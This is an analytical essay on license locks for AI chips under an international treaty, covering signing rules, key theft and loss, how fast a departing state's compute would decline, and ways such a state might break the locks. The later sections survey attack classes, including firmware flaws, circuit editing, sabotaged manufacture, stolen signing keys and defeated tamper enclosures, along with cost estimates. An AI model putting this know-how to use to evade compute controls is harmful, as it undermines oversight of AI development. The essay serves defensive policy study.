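The detailed signing arrangement in Aarne and Petrie is for updates to the rules that flexHEG chips enforce. A small set of approvers, probably major states or groups of states, would each have a public key configured into the guarantee processor when the device is assembled. All of them would have to sign every update.

They prefer unanimity because a majority could write rules against one member, for example by slowing down a type of chip that mainly that state uses. They expect major states to demand a veto for this reason, even in a system of weighted votes. They put the votes needed for a veto at *n* − *k*, but that would leave the other members with *k* votes, enough to pass the update, so a veto takes *n* − *k* + 1. Vetoes are a problem for any treaty that relies on lapsing licenses, because a state with a veto over licenses can stop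 everyone's chips when it leaves.

As in the project's 2024 report, updates would expire so that owners could not keep running old rules. Each update would include its own time limit, perhaps three months, or one month for the earliest versions so that bugs get fixed quickly. A device with an expired update would lock down or fall back to a restrictive baseline.

If licenses expire and every approver must sign the next update, any approver could demand concessions in exchange for its signature, because all the devices would lock down without it. In the worst case, an approver would secretly find a way around the restrictions on its own chips and then refuse to sign, which would disable its rivals' chips and leave its own running.

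Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group, such as a majority of approvers, extend the life of the current update without changing the rules. In the simplest version, one signature would be enough, but that would allow a different abuse. If all the approvers signed a stricter update after learning of a new danger, one of them could secretly extend the old update too and keep using it in some of its data centers.

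They consider several remedies:

- Requiring more signatures for an extension makes secret extensions harder, but it also makes hostage-taking easier again. With three approvers and a majority rule, two could hold out together against the third.
- Chips could prove remotely which version they are running and refuse to return to an older one. A state might still claim that some chips had been lost in transit and run them in a secret data center.
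- Each approver's private key could sit inside a guarantee processor that numbers or dates everything it signs, so that it could not approve two conflicting versions. How this would work in detail is still a research question.

They also suggest that states might accept the veto, on the view that AI development with worldwide consequences should need every major power's consent.

If one approver left the treaty, this arrangement would probably not stop its chips. Suppose any two of three approvers, A, B and C, can extend an update, and A leaves. B and C cannot change the rules without A's signature, but they can keep extending the current ones. An extension is a signed file that would presumably work on any device with that version installed, so A could keep its chips running by getting a copy. The chips would also keep enforcing the rules A had just renounced. That would be a good result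 if the aim was to hold A to the rules, but not if it was to take away A's computing power. To stop A's chips, B and C would have to keep the file from leaking out of any of their data centers, or make it valid only for named chips, as an operating license is.

### Why one major state's signature might be enough

For operating licenses, Aarne and Petrie suggest the opposite rule. A license from any one of a set of major states would be valid, so chips would stop only if all of those states refused to sign. Both rules protect major states from each other, because each state can block a hostile rule change by withholding its signature and prevent a hostile lapse by signing licenses itself.

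This protection defeats the lapse for any major state, which could leave the treaty and sign its own licenses. A smaller state would lose its licenses only if every major state refused to sign them, so support from one would be enough to keep its chips running.

The treaty could bar each state from licensing chips on its own territory, so that A would need a signature from B or C. With three blocs, this has the same effect as the two-of-three rule, since B and C could still disable A's chips by refusing together. No signing rule can guarantee that a state will never be cut off by the others while also ensuring that they can cut it off if it leaves. At most, the rule can set how many states must agree to a shutdown, or what a shutdown would do, for instance by leaving every chip a baseline allowance.

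### Is the lapse automatic?

A chip stops automatically when its last license runs out. Before then, someone has to decide that a state has left, work out which chips the decision covers and stop signing licenses for them.

In the published designs, the licensing authority chooses whether to refuse a license. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* lists operating licenses among its "discretionary enforcement mechanisms", which an authority can use against a particular user or device. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, the paper that set out Petrie's firmware design, a regulator that finds chips missing during an inspection can stop licensing those chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let the authority weigh current risk levels, the operator's legal status and compliance with safety protocols.

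An issuer that signs thousands of licenses a second needs servers to do it, working from a list of approved chips. The servers would keep signing licenses for A's chips until officials in B and C removed those chips from the list. A's chips would stop when they received no new licenses, but the officials would first have to give an explicit order, and A could lobby, threaten or bargain with them until they gave it.

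The first decision, whether a state has left, is easy if the state gives formal notice of withdrawal. But a state might instead suspend its participation, bar inspectors while insisting that it is still a member, or have two rival governments that disagree about its membership. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the other parties have never formally settled whether it is still a member.

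The issuer must also decide which chips are A's, because each license is for a chip, not a country. Some chips in A's territory may belong to companies from B, and companies from A may rent or own chips in C. The treaty would have to specify whether location or ownership counts, and the issuer would need reliable records of both. Koopmanschap and Barten found that seven of the eight proposals they compared include a register of chip locations. If A's agents could register chips under a company in C, the issuer might unknowingly keep licensing A's chips.

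Treaty members could make refusal more automatic by reversing the default. The servers might sign for a state only if it had confirmed its membership that month, so a state that sent no confirmation would lose its licenses. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) formally models such a default for deployed AI agents rather than states. In each period, the people affected by an agent contribute for or against it. The agent receives a license for more computing only if an outside check finds it safe and its support is broad enough and exceeds the opposition by a set margin. Otherwise it gets nothing. A halted agent needs a larger margin to restart than a running agent needs to continue.

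Even this model relies on a verifier, with one part that attests facts and another that judges whether harm occurred. A treaty would have the same division. Software can confirm that a notice of withdrawal has arrived, but people would have to judge whether a state that still sends its monthly confirmation has abandoned the treaty in practice. A strict default could also punish a loyal member if a cyberattack or a clerical error blocked its confirmation. The members would therefore probably want a grace period, and someone would have to decide when to grant one.

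A could ask for the reverse guarantee, that the others must keep signing until A files a notice. The signing keys could sit in tamper-resistant processors that run agreed software, similar to those Aarne and Petrie suggest for preventing conflicting approvals. The software could reject any instruction to drop a member early. But B and C could still unplug the machines, which would stop them from signing.

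### Stolen keys and lost keys

Requiring several signatures also protects against theft, which is why Petrie recommends a quorum of independent parties. Under a two-of-three rule, an outsider would have to steal two keys, but a departing member already has one and needs only one more. Under a *k*-of-*n* rule it needs *k* − 1 more, and it could start looking for them long before it announced it was leaving.

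If the public key is part of a chip's wiring, a stolen private key will work for as long as the chip does. Petrie would use different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would unlock only one batch. On chips with updatable firmware, the members could replace the compromised key, but the thief would skip the update and sign new licenses for the old firmware.

Losing a key is a more ordinary danger. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a scholarly society for cryptography experts, had to annul its online election. Three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result, and the rules required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee permanently lost his part, as Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* recounts. The society reran the election and, according to heise online's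 *WTF*, decided to require only two of the three parts in future.

If a treaty required all its members to sign and one of them lost its key, every chip would stop, and chips with fixed public keys could never run again. Suppose each of three signers has a 1% chance of losing its key in a given year, independently of the others. If all three must sign, the chance that signing becomes impossible is about 3%. If two are enough, it falls to about 0.03%. Requiring more signatures has the opposite effect on the risk from theft. If each key also has an independent 1% chance of being stolen, a thief could forge licenses in about 3% of years when any one signature is enough, 0.03% when two are needed and 0.0001% when all three are. Thefts by a capable intelligence service would be far from independent, so the real risks would be higher.

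If each license needs signatures from two of three member states and A leaves, B and C must both sign every license, with no spare key. Losing or destroying either key would stop both states' chips, so A would have a reason to attack those keys. Manufacturers could prepare by building the public keys of reserve signers into every chip.

Alternatively, the members could split a single private key into shares, as the cryptologists did. The chips would need only one public key, and the remaining members could issue new shares to a new group without changing any hardware. They would also have to destroy their old shares, because A could still combine its old share with any others that survived.

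Backup copies of a private key guard against loss but give thieves more targets. They also make it harder for members to prove that they have not cheated. Under a two-of-three rule, C would want to know that B was not secretly signing licenses for A. Proving that no license exists is much harder than proving that one was signed, since the license itself is proof of signing. Petrie and Aarne, discussing the same problem for firmware updates, think it would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the key. That evidence would be worthless if B had even one undeclared backup.

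## How fast would a departing state's computing power fall?

If the other members of a treaty stopped renewing a departing state's licenses, each licensed chip would run until its current license and any saved ones ran out. How quickly the state's computing power fell would depend on how many days its current and saved licenses would last when renewals stopped. How much remained would depend on how many of its chips could run without a license.

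### From the announcement to the last license

The state first announces that it is leaving. If the treaty requires notice, the state remains a member during the notice period and would presumably keep receiving licenses. The members then refuse the next renewals, and the chips use up their remaining allowances and any licenses their owners have saved.

Suppose that each license lasts *L* days and that expiry dates fall evenly, so that 1/*L* of the locked chips come up for renewal each day. After *t* days without renewals, *t*/*L* of the locked chips have stopped. If locked chips supply a share *s* of the state's computing power, the fraction it has left is

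(1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *t*/*L*)

until *t* reaches *L*. From then on the state has only its unlocked chips, which supply 1 − *s*.

If a state has 70% of its computing power in locked chips, and their 30-day licenses expire at an even rate, it loses about 2.3 percentage points of its original computing power a day after leaving the treaty. After 15 days, half of the locked chips have stopped and the state has 65% of its computing power left (30% + 35%). After 30 days, it has 30%.

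A notice period and saved licenses both delay the whole decline. The table shows the effect of 90 days' notice, during which renewals continue, and of one unopened 30-day license per chip. Days count from the announcement.

| Notice period | Saved licenses per chip | Decline begins | 65% left | 30% left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Day 0 | Day 15 | Day 30 |
| None | One | Day 30 | Day 45 | Day 60 |
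| 90 days | None | Day 90 | Day 105 | Day 120 |
| 90 days | One | Day 120 | Day 135 | Day 150 |

In the slowest case, the state keeps its full computing power for four months after announcing that it will leave. Over the whole 150 days, it can do 93% of the computing it would have done as a member.

The members could make the departing state's computing power fall faster by issuing shorter licenses toward the end of the notice period. If every license in the final weeks lasted one day and no chip had a spare license, the locked chips would stop within a day of the state's departure. The treaty would have to allow this explicitly, or the state could complain that it was losing a member's rights before it had left.

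The result also depends on expiry dates being spread evenly. If every chip renewed on the first of the month, a state could leave on the second and keep its full computing power for almost a month before losing 70% of it in a day. The formula doesn't count any chips the state makes or buys after it leaves.

### Saved licenses and leftover allowances

Owners can save licenses if they obtain them faster than their chips use them. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* suggests that regulators could require attestation that a chip has used its earlier licenses before issuing more. In that design, the chip records a license's number when it starts using the license, so the record alone would not show how much of the license was left. If the issuer sent the next license as soon as it saw the record, each chip would have up to one spare. The issuer could instead wait until the current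 license had almost run out, but then a late delivery would stop the chip.

Each license for Petrie's security blocks must match a fresh random number (a nonce) that the block generates, so an owner cannot collect licenses for numbers that do not exist yet. The owner can still build up an allowance, because the design does not limit how much a block can hold. Loading ten licenses in one afternoon would store ten licenses' worth of work in the chip. The issuer could refuse to sign so often, but a random number does not identify the block that produced it, so the issuer would need other evidence to count licenses for each chip. Building a cap on the allowance into each block would be simpler.

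Chips of both designs lose their stored allowance when they are powered off, so restarts would make computing power fall faster than the formula predicts. Unopened firmware licenses would survive a restart. If 1% of the chips lost power on any given day, about a quarter would have lost their stored allowance after 30 days. A state that expected to leave would have good reason to protect its power supply and postpone maintenance.

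Members that stay in the treaty also suffer this loss whenever they restart a chip. Designers could prevent it by keeping the count in protected memory, but a departing state could then switch off some of its chips and save their allowances for later. On chips with a secure clock, a fixed expiry date would limit all these forms of saving.

### Short licenses and long ones

The computing power of the state described above would fall to 30% in about a week with the roughly weekly license in the firmware example, or in a day with daily licenses. Petrie's 2025 paper uses daily licenses for some kinds of security block and suggests monthly ones for blocks that rely on stored secret bits. A chip containing both kinds would fail once enough of the blocks with daily licenses had stopped, even if the monthly licenses had weeks left.

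Licenses that short might use up the fuses in the firmware design. Over a five-year life, a chip with 100 spare fuses could start a new license only every 18 days, and a chip with 30 could do so only every two months.

Short licenses are also risky for members that have done nothing wrong. If a cyberattack stopped the issuer from signing for a week, members with daily licenses would lose the use of all their locked chips within the first day. With 30-day licenses, a member with 70% of its computing power in locked chips would still have 84% of its total power at the end of the week. The formula for a departing state also applies to an outage, because a chip's license lapses whether the issuer refuses to renew it or the connection is broken.

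Early renewal would protect members from outages better than the licenses of several days that Petrie recommends. If every chip renewed when it had seven days left and added the new license to the old one, as the security blocks can, members could get through a week's outage whatever the length of the license. After a refusal, a state would have seven days at full power with either one-day or 30-day licenses, but it would reach its final level on day 8 with one-day licenses and not until day 37 with 30-day licenses.

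Short licenses with a fixed reserve therefore give a much sharper cutoff for the same protection, though the issuer has to sign 30 times as many licenses. The reserve still limits how fast a departing state's computing power can fall, because the state can keep using its chips for as long as members allow themselves for repairs.

### Shutdown, slower chips or a ban on large training runs

The formula assumes that a chip stops completely when its license lapses. If the chip kept a fraction *f* of its normal speed, the state's final level would be (1 − *s*) + *sf*. Cutting lapsed chips to 1% of normal speed, as in RAND's version, is almost the same as a shutdown, since the state in the example would end at 30.7% instead of 30%. Cutting them to half speed would leave it with 65%, which would do less harm to hospitals and businesses that depend on the chips but would also be a much weaker penalty.

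If only large training runs needed a license, an option that Aarne and Petrie also consider, the state would keep all its computing power after a lapse but could not train large models on its locked chips. Most users might hardly notice. The developers of the most advanced models probably use less than half of the world's AI computing, according to *Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI.

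A state could also work around a training ban more easily than a shutdown. It could move everyday work onto its locked chips and use all its unlocked chips for training. In the example, that would free 30% of its computing power for training. After a complete shutdown, the same unlocked chips would have to handle training and everything else.

Complete shutdown would also disrupt large training runs early in the decline. If a run used 100,000 locked chips with 30-day licenses and no spares, about 3,300 chips would stop on the first day and another 3,300 on the next. Engineers would have to keep finding replacements or rearranging the work.

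### How much computing power has no lock?

Today *s* is zero, because no AI chip in service has a lock of this kind. If a treaty took effect tomorrow and a state left the next day, the state would lose no computing power.

Suppose every new chip has a lock from some date on, and all older chips stay in service without one. The faster total computing capacity grows, the faster the older chips' share of it shrinks. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's AI computing capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold a year. The table compares that rate with 1.5-fold a year, which might apply to a state with limited access to new chips.

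| Years since all new chips had locks | Unlocked share at 2.6-fold growth | Unlocked share at 1.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 67% |
| 2 | 15% | 44% |
| 3 | 6% | 30% |

At the faster rate, 70% of a state's computing power would be in locked chips after about 15 months, and at the slower rate after three years. The older chips would supply a smaller share of the capacity for running AI agents. Li found that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, and at that rate the older chips would supply about 22% of it after one year.

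The loss would be smaller in absolute terms than these percentages suggest. Even if every license lapsed, the state's older chips would keep working, leaving it with as much computing power as it had when the scheme began. The longer manufacturers take to start shipping locked chips, the higher that level would be. If they took two years and the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the state could fall back on nearly seven times the computing power it has now.

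Retrofitting older chips would lower that level. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests that governments could order owners to install licensing firmware, or make installation a condition of easier export approval for future purchases or of keeping a warranty. A state that had already left could ignore these measures, so the other members would need to obtain attestations of the new firmware before the state left.

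Each chip's manufacturer would also have to sign the firmware. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google's own TPU chips have almost as much computing power as 4 million H100s, close to a fifth of the world total at the end of 2025. In China, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power, at least by rated performance. A Chinese company would therefore have to sign firmware that lets other countries cut off many of China's chips.

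Aarne and Petrie expect a treaty to begin with a census of existing chips, based on manufacturers' records and any government registries. They hope some chips could be returned for retrofitting, and would have inspectors check that the rest were not being gathered into large unregistered clusters. Those inspections would presumably end when a state left, and it could then combine its unlocked chips freely. Koopmanschap and Barten would put every chip in a monitored facility where the operator could cut the power as a last resort, but that safeguard would also fail once the state controlled the building.

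Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer graphics chips, even though the best gaming models are not far behind data center chips in AI performance. They argue that too few exist to build very large clusters, and that intelligence agencies would notice a state buying them up. A state that had openly left the treaty would not need to hide its purchases, but the limited supply would still restrict the size of its clusters.

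A census would miss some chips. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten estimated how many, using Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset that runs to the end of 2025. It covers 20.2 million AI chips, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million chips, or about 5% of the total, unaccounted for.

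Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, the large data centers that Epoch AI had identified held only 15% of the chips. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) describes a later Epoch AI list of more than 60 sites with the computing power of about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed total. That list includes sites still under construction, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

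A departing state can seize any chip on its territory, so where chips are matters more than who owns them. According to Epoch AI's ownership data, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and five American companies owned more than 70%, wherever their chips were. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself.

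The ownership data leave out smuggled chips, which could be a large share of one country's computing power even if they are a small share of the world's. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's computing power. If a state in that position locked every recorded chip and kept the smuggled ones hidden, *s* would be about 0.67, and a third of its computing power would keep working even if its licenses were not renewed.

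## Could a departing state break the lock on chips it already holds?

When a state's licenses lapse, its locked chips stop computing, but they remain in its data centers. The state can expel the inspectors, take down the cameras and open every machine. It may also have spent years working on how to break the lock before announcing its withdrawal.

No one knows how long the lock would hold. As of December 2026, no independent team has published an attempt to break a license lock on an AI accelerator, and no chip with such a lock is in service. The evidence from published designs and the history of other secure devices suggests that the outcome would depend mainly on whether one discovery could unlock all of the state's chips or its engineers would have to work on them one at a time.

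### An owner with nothing to hide

In the 2025 paper on security blocks, Petrie designs mainly against a non-state group that has hardware expertise and perhaps $1 billion, and that tries to unlock chips in secret. The aim is to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips. Petrie calls a state openly attacking its chips the "ambitious" case. Such a state may have helped design or make the chips, may know of secret weaknesses in cryptography, and may already own the equipment for sophisticated physical attacks.

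Secrecy limits how many people can work on an attack. Petrie and Aarne point out that a company cheating its regulator can involve only a few trusted employees. Volkswagen's emissions fraud, one of the larger known cases, involved dozens. Petrie and Aarne think a state's secret program might employ hundreds of specialists, and a state that openly broke its commitments might employ thousands. A state working openly could also ruin as many chips as it liked while learning to break the lock.

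Leaving the treaty also makes tamper-evident seals and cameras, a common type of protection, useless. They leave evidence of an attack for an inspector to find but don't stop it. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for states, as it is for the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check declared nuclear material. That makes sense for a member that wants to stay in good standing, but a state that has left has no reason to care whether anyone sees the broken seals. Petrie and Aarne say that against an owner like this, the device must permanently disable the chip before the owner can get past the lock.

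The other members would also lose the ability to repair the lock. While a state belongs to the treaty, they can fix a flaw by making an update a condition of the next license. After it leaves, it receives no licenses and has no reason to install updates, so any flaw discovered later will stay unpatched on its chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* warns that owners could exploit a single flawed firmware release indefinitely on chips that had not been updated beyond it.

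A state could find a flaw in the lock while it was still a member, keep it secret and use it on the day it left. It would then lose almost none of its computing power. Even the suspicion that a state had done this could do harm, since *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that mutual verification may fail if states think it likely enough that someone has subverted the monitoring of chips.

### One chip or every chip

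The published designs consider five broad kinds of weakness. They differ most in how far a single success would spread.

| Weakness | Proposed defenses | What one success unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the firmware or the lock's logic | Testing, outside review, and updates that block old versions | Every chip with the same flaw |
| Interference with a running chip | Repeated checks, and detectors that cancel the allowance | One chip, perhaps only for a time |
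| Physical editing of circuits | Many scattered locks, and enclosures that destroy the chip | One chip |
| A stolen or misused signing key | Several signers, secure storage, and separate keys for each batch | Every chip that accepts the key |
| Sabotage in design or manufacture | Audits, and dismantling a sample of finished chips | Every chip of that design or batch |

Exploiting a firmware flaw is the cheapest way to unlock many chips, because engineers can copy a working exploit to every chip at almost no cost. A more complicated lock gives them more places to look for flaws. If a flexHEG device blocks only certain kinds of work, such as large training runs, a state might also disguise forbidden work as permitted work. Disguising the work wouldn't help against a lock that only counts clock cycles.

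Signing keys carry a similar risk, and a departing state might not have to steal one. If the chips' manufacturer is under its jurisdiction, the state could order the company to sign firmware without a license check. A manufacturer can also remove a restriction by accident. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast its RTX 3060 graphics card could mine cryptocurrency, and said several layers of security protected the limit. Nvidia then released a driver that removed the limit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060*. It told TechRadar, in *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*, that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already downloaded it.

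Ansari worries more about sabotage than about any attack on finished chips, because a hidden flaw would spread through a whole production run. A state that helped to design or build the lock could leave itself a way in. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two US encryption standards. Besides joint inspection of manufacture, they suggest testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If someone had sabotaged 1,000 chips, the chance that the sample would include at least one of them is 63%, and for 10,000 chips it is more than 99.99%. The sampled chips would then need imaging detailed enough to reveal the change. Even perfect imaging only shows whether a chip matches its approved design, so it would miss a weakness in the design itself.

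Physical attacks are slower because engineers must repeat them on each chip. According to Petrie and Aarne, the feasibility of large-scale attacks depends on how often the attacks succeed, how much equipment the state has, and how much time and money each chip takes. Nobody has published these figures for a locked AI chip.

Suppose the state in the earlier example, with 70% of its computing power in locked chips, has 200,000 of them. It sets up 1,000 workstations that each treat one chip a day, and half the attempts ruin the chip. After 200 days it has 100,000 working chips and 100,000 dead ones, and its computing power has recovered from 30% to 65% of the original level. Over the same period, the world's AI computing capacity has grown by about 70%, at the growth rate Li estimated. The state has broken the lock, but doing so took more than half a year and destroyed about a third of its computing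 power. If it had found a firmware flaw instead, it could have restarted all 200,000 chips as quickly as its engineers could install a program.

A state can also bear the cost of developing an attack more easily than a smuggler can, because it can spread the cost over more chips. A $1 billion research program costs $100,000 per chip if it unlocks 10,000 chips, but only $1,000 per chip if it unlocks a million.

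Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a very capable state to edit or probe thousands of chips individually. That judgment is reasonable for a chip with thousands of separate locks, but weaker for the firmware design, where one well-placed physical change might be enough to break the lock. Petrie acknowledged in the 2024 paper that the firmware system would be open to physical attack unless manufacturers also changed the hardware.

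### Do thousands of locks reverse the attacker's advantage?

In computer security, a defender usually has to stop every attack, because an attacker needs only one to succeed. Petrie argues that thousands of security blocks would reverse this, because the attacker would have to get past "every single" block without damaging the chip. Elsewhere in the paper, Petrie says the attacker would need to disable only a majority of them. The true number would depend on how well the chip could work around parts that don't work.

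The argument is strong against attacks on one block at a time, whether the attacker has to alter every block or only half of them. Suppose a chip has 10,000 blocks, and any failed alteration ruins it. If 99.9% of alterations succeed, only about one chip in 22,000 survives the alteration of every block, and about one in 150 survives the alteration of half. The attacker would need near-perfect tools to do much better. At a success rate of 99.99% per block, 37% of chips would survive the alteration of all 10,000 blocks.

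At one minute per block, a machine would also need a week to edit one chip, and 1,000 machines would need almost four years to edit 200,000. Petrie adds that the circuits in advanced chips are smaller than the most common editing tools can resolve, though a state may have better tools. Designers could also place each block's security circuits beside the circuits that do useful work, so that a careless edit would break both.

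These calculations assume that defeating one block doesn't help with the next, but blocks made from the same design would share its mistakes. If their random number generators had the same bias, numbers might repeat and old licenses might work again. If engineers found a useful path through the chip that no block controlled, they could write software that used only that path and run it on every chip. A forged signature would satisfy all the blocks that relied on the same key.

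Petrie anticipates most of these problems. Auditors would check that several blocks control every path. Each block could combine several sources of randomness. Designers could include the blocks that need no public-key cryptography, vary the physical layout, and use several signature algorithms, some of which should withstand quantum computers.

Mixing designs helps only if no single type of block is too common. If a chip had 10,000 blocks split equally among four types, breaking one type would leave 7,500 locked. But if 80% of the blocks used the main design and the chip could run with a majority of its blocks open, one flaw in that design would unlock the chip. Designers would need to know how many locked blocks a chip can tolerate, and keep every type below the number an attacker needs to open. Petrie doesn't give proportions. Each extra type would also need its own testing, which adds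 to the work of fitting the blocks into a chip.

### Enclosures that destroy the chip

A tamper-responding enclosure would make physical attacks more expensive by disabling the chip when someone breaks in. In one design that Petrie and Aarne describe, a conductive mesh runs through the walls of the enclosure, and a circuit measures the mesh's electrical properties. Cutting the mesh changes the measurement, which causes the enclosure to disable the chip. Other sensors could detect lasers, radiation or sudden changes in temperature. A battery would keep the circuit and sensors working after the owner cut the power.

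The response to tampering could be a voltage surge, blowing many one-time fuses in the chip, or a reactive material that burns through critical parts. Manufacturers could add the voltage surge to existing designs, but the fuses would have to be part of the chip from the start.

Petrie and Aarne also consider an enclosure that needs no battery. It would derive a secret key from the physical characteristics of its own walls and use that key to decrypt something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware. Breaking the wall would destroy the key. However, a state that obtained the decrypted firmware once could use it on all its chips instead of attacking them one by one, and a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

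AI chips are much harder to enclose than the small security devices that engineers have protected this way for decades. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to leave through the protected wall. Chips also break down. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed most of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. Technicians could not repair a chip inside a permanently sealed enclosure. One large enclosure around many chips, with some spares, would probably be quicker to design and deploy than individual enclosures. But it would have a larger surface to defend, and a state that got through it would reach all the chips inside.

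Published tests have covered only parts of such a system. The Future of Life Institute (2023) and Mithril Security demonstrated an early form of hardware-backed governance and said that its security needed more testing for some uses. The BSides Las Vegas talk *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) reported attempts to destroy an older Nvidia chip, the P100, with small explosive charges. Five of eight setups destroyed the chip or knocked it loose, and the other three left it intact or had no clear effect. The speaker left combining the charges with advanced tamper detection to future work. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that detects intrusion by radio, which its developers had tried only with metal probes.

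Complete enclosures exist for small cryptographic devices. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such hardware. No one has publicly broken them. According to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, researchers did extract a key from an older top-rated IBM device, the 4758, which went on sale in 1998. The lack of a public break of the current devices is weak evidence about what states can do, since an intelligence agency that could open one would keep that secret.

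Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they find it difficult to estimate the cost per device. That cost matters far more to a treaty than whether a break is possible. A state would pay $500 a chip to break the lock, but if it cost $50,000 a chip and ruined many chips along the way, the state might do better to buy new ones.

Better enclosures may come from efforts to protect AI models from theft. Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked a tamper-resistant module for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, eighth in importance among AI security needs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for accelerators that protect models even when someone physically attacks the hardware. Preventing theft is harder in one respect, because a thief may need to open only one device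 to copy a model, while a departing state would have to open thousands. An enclosure that can't reliably prevent theft might therefore still be adequate for a treaty.

### How other secure hardware has held up

Microsoft's Xbox One console went more than a decade before a researcher publicly broke its hardware defenses in 2026, TechSpot reported. The method works only on the original model and requires physical changes to each console, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*. Similar protection on AI chips would suit a treaty fairly well, because the chips lose much of their value in a few years and the owner would still have to alter each one. However, a state might break the lock sooner, because it has laboratories and reasons to hurry that the console's attackers lacked.

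The protected areas inside ordinary processors have proved less secure. Unmitigated Risk mentions two recent cases in which researchers extracted keys from them. In one, they used a $1,000 device to obtain attestation keys, which sign a chip's reports about itself. A treaty member with such a key could fake those reports and hide a stockpile of licenses, but could not make new ones.

VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, announced in January 2026, extends confidential computing to all the connections among its 72 graphics processors. That makes it harder to intercept data moving between chips, but a license lock also has to withstand an owner who attacks the chips themselves. Ansari notes that confidential computing is generally not meant to resist sophisticated physical attacks, and quotes RAND's finding that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the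 GPU itself from physical attack".

Aarne and Petrie give commercial reasons for this. Chip companies usually design for less determined attackers than a state, they rush to release products before their competitors, and their customers can't easily judge how secure a chip is. A slower, open process with expert reviewers could probably produce a much stronger design, so treaty members who paid for such a process might achieve better security than the history of commercial hardware suggests.

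Outside testing would be essential to that process. Petrie's 2024 paper recommends that researchers with no ties to the manufacturers attack the design before anyone relies on it, because a manufacturer has an interest in keeping costs and disruption low. Aarne and Petrie propose letting security researchers obtain randomly chosen devices and rewarding those who find flaws. This would expose many weaknesses before a state could use them, though a member's own experts might keep their best discoveries to themselves.

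### What AI changed in 2026

Gekker and colleagues warn that AI's growing abilities help attackers find software vulnerabilities and carry out cyberattacks on a larger scale. A state trying to unlock its chips would need only one suitable flaw, and it could search for one by running AI tools on whatever computing power it had left.

Treaty members could use the same tools before the chips were made. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys this use of AI and includes a case study of an AI accelerator. One promising method is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a design meets its specification. Nvidia appears to have verified some of its chips' security logic this way, according to Petrie and Aarne. AI systems became much better at writing computer-checked proofs during 2026, which should make the method cheaper and let engineers apply it to larger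 designs.

Formal verification would help most with a small, simple lock, because engineers could state exactly what it should do and prove that it does nothing else. It is less useful for a physical enclosure because, as Aarne and Petrie note, physical defenses are harder to verify formally than firmware or a chip's logical design. Designers also have to find the flaws in a circuit before the factory makes it, while a departing state can keep searching for them for years, with better AI each year.

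A mathematical method for forging signatures would be the most damaging discovery, because it would unlock every chip that relied on the broken algorithm. AI produced several results on signature algorithms in 2026, but none is known to threaten a license lock today. In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a way to recover the private key for a small test version of HAWK, a signature algorithm being considered as a US standard. The attack took less than four hours on one server and did not affect any system in use, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026).

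On November 30, Anthropic published a new way for quantum computers to attack two standards meant to resist them, including the signature standard ML-DSA. The attack would need far more operations than there are atoms in the universe (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). Three companion papers supported the security of the mathematics behind these standards.

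Another announcement may matter more for existing lock designs. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that unreleased models had helped their researchers find other cryptographic weaknesses, according to a security newsletter by BagheeraAltered (2026), *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where*. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect the US post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. They have nevertheless brought forward their own switch to post-quantum algorithms by several years, to the first half of 2027.

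Petrie's main security block uses ECDSA, an older algorithm that is not designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. According to the newsletter, Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting one common type of ECDSA key from March 15, 2027, when it is used by certificate authorities, the organizations that vouch for websites. This does not prove that anyone can forge an ECDSA signature. But browsers and websites can change algorithms in a few months, while a security block's algorithm and public key are wired into the circuit for as long as the chip lasts.

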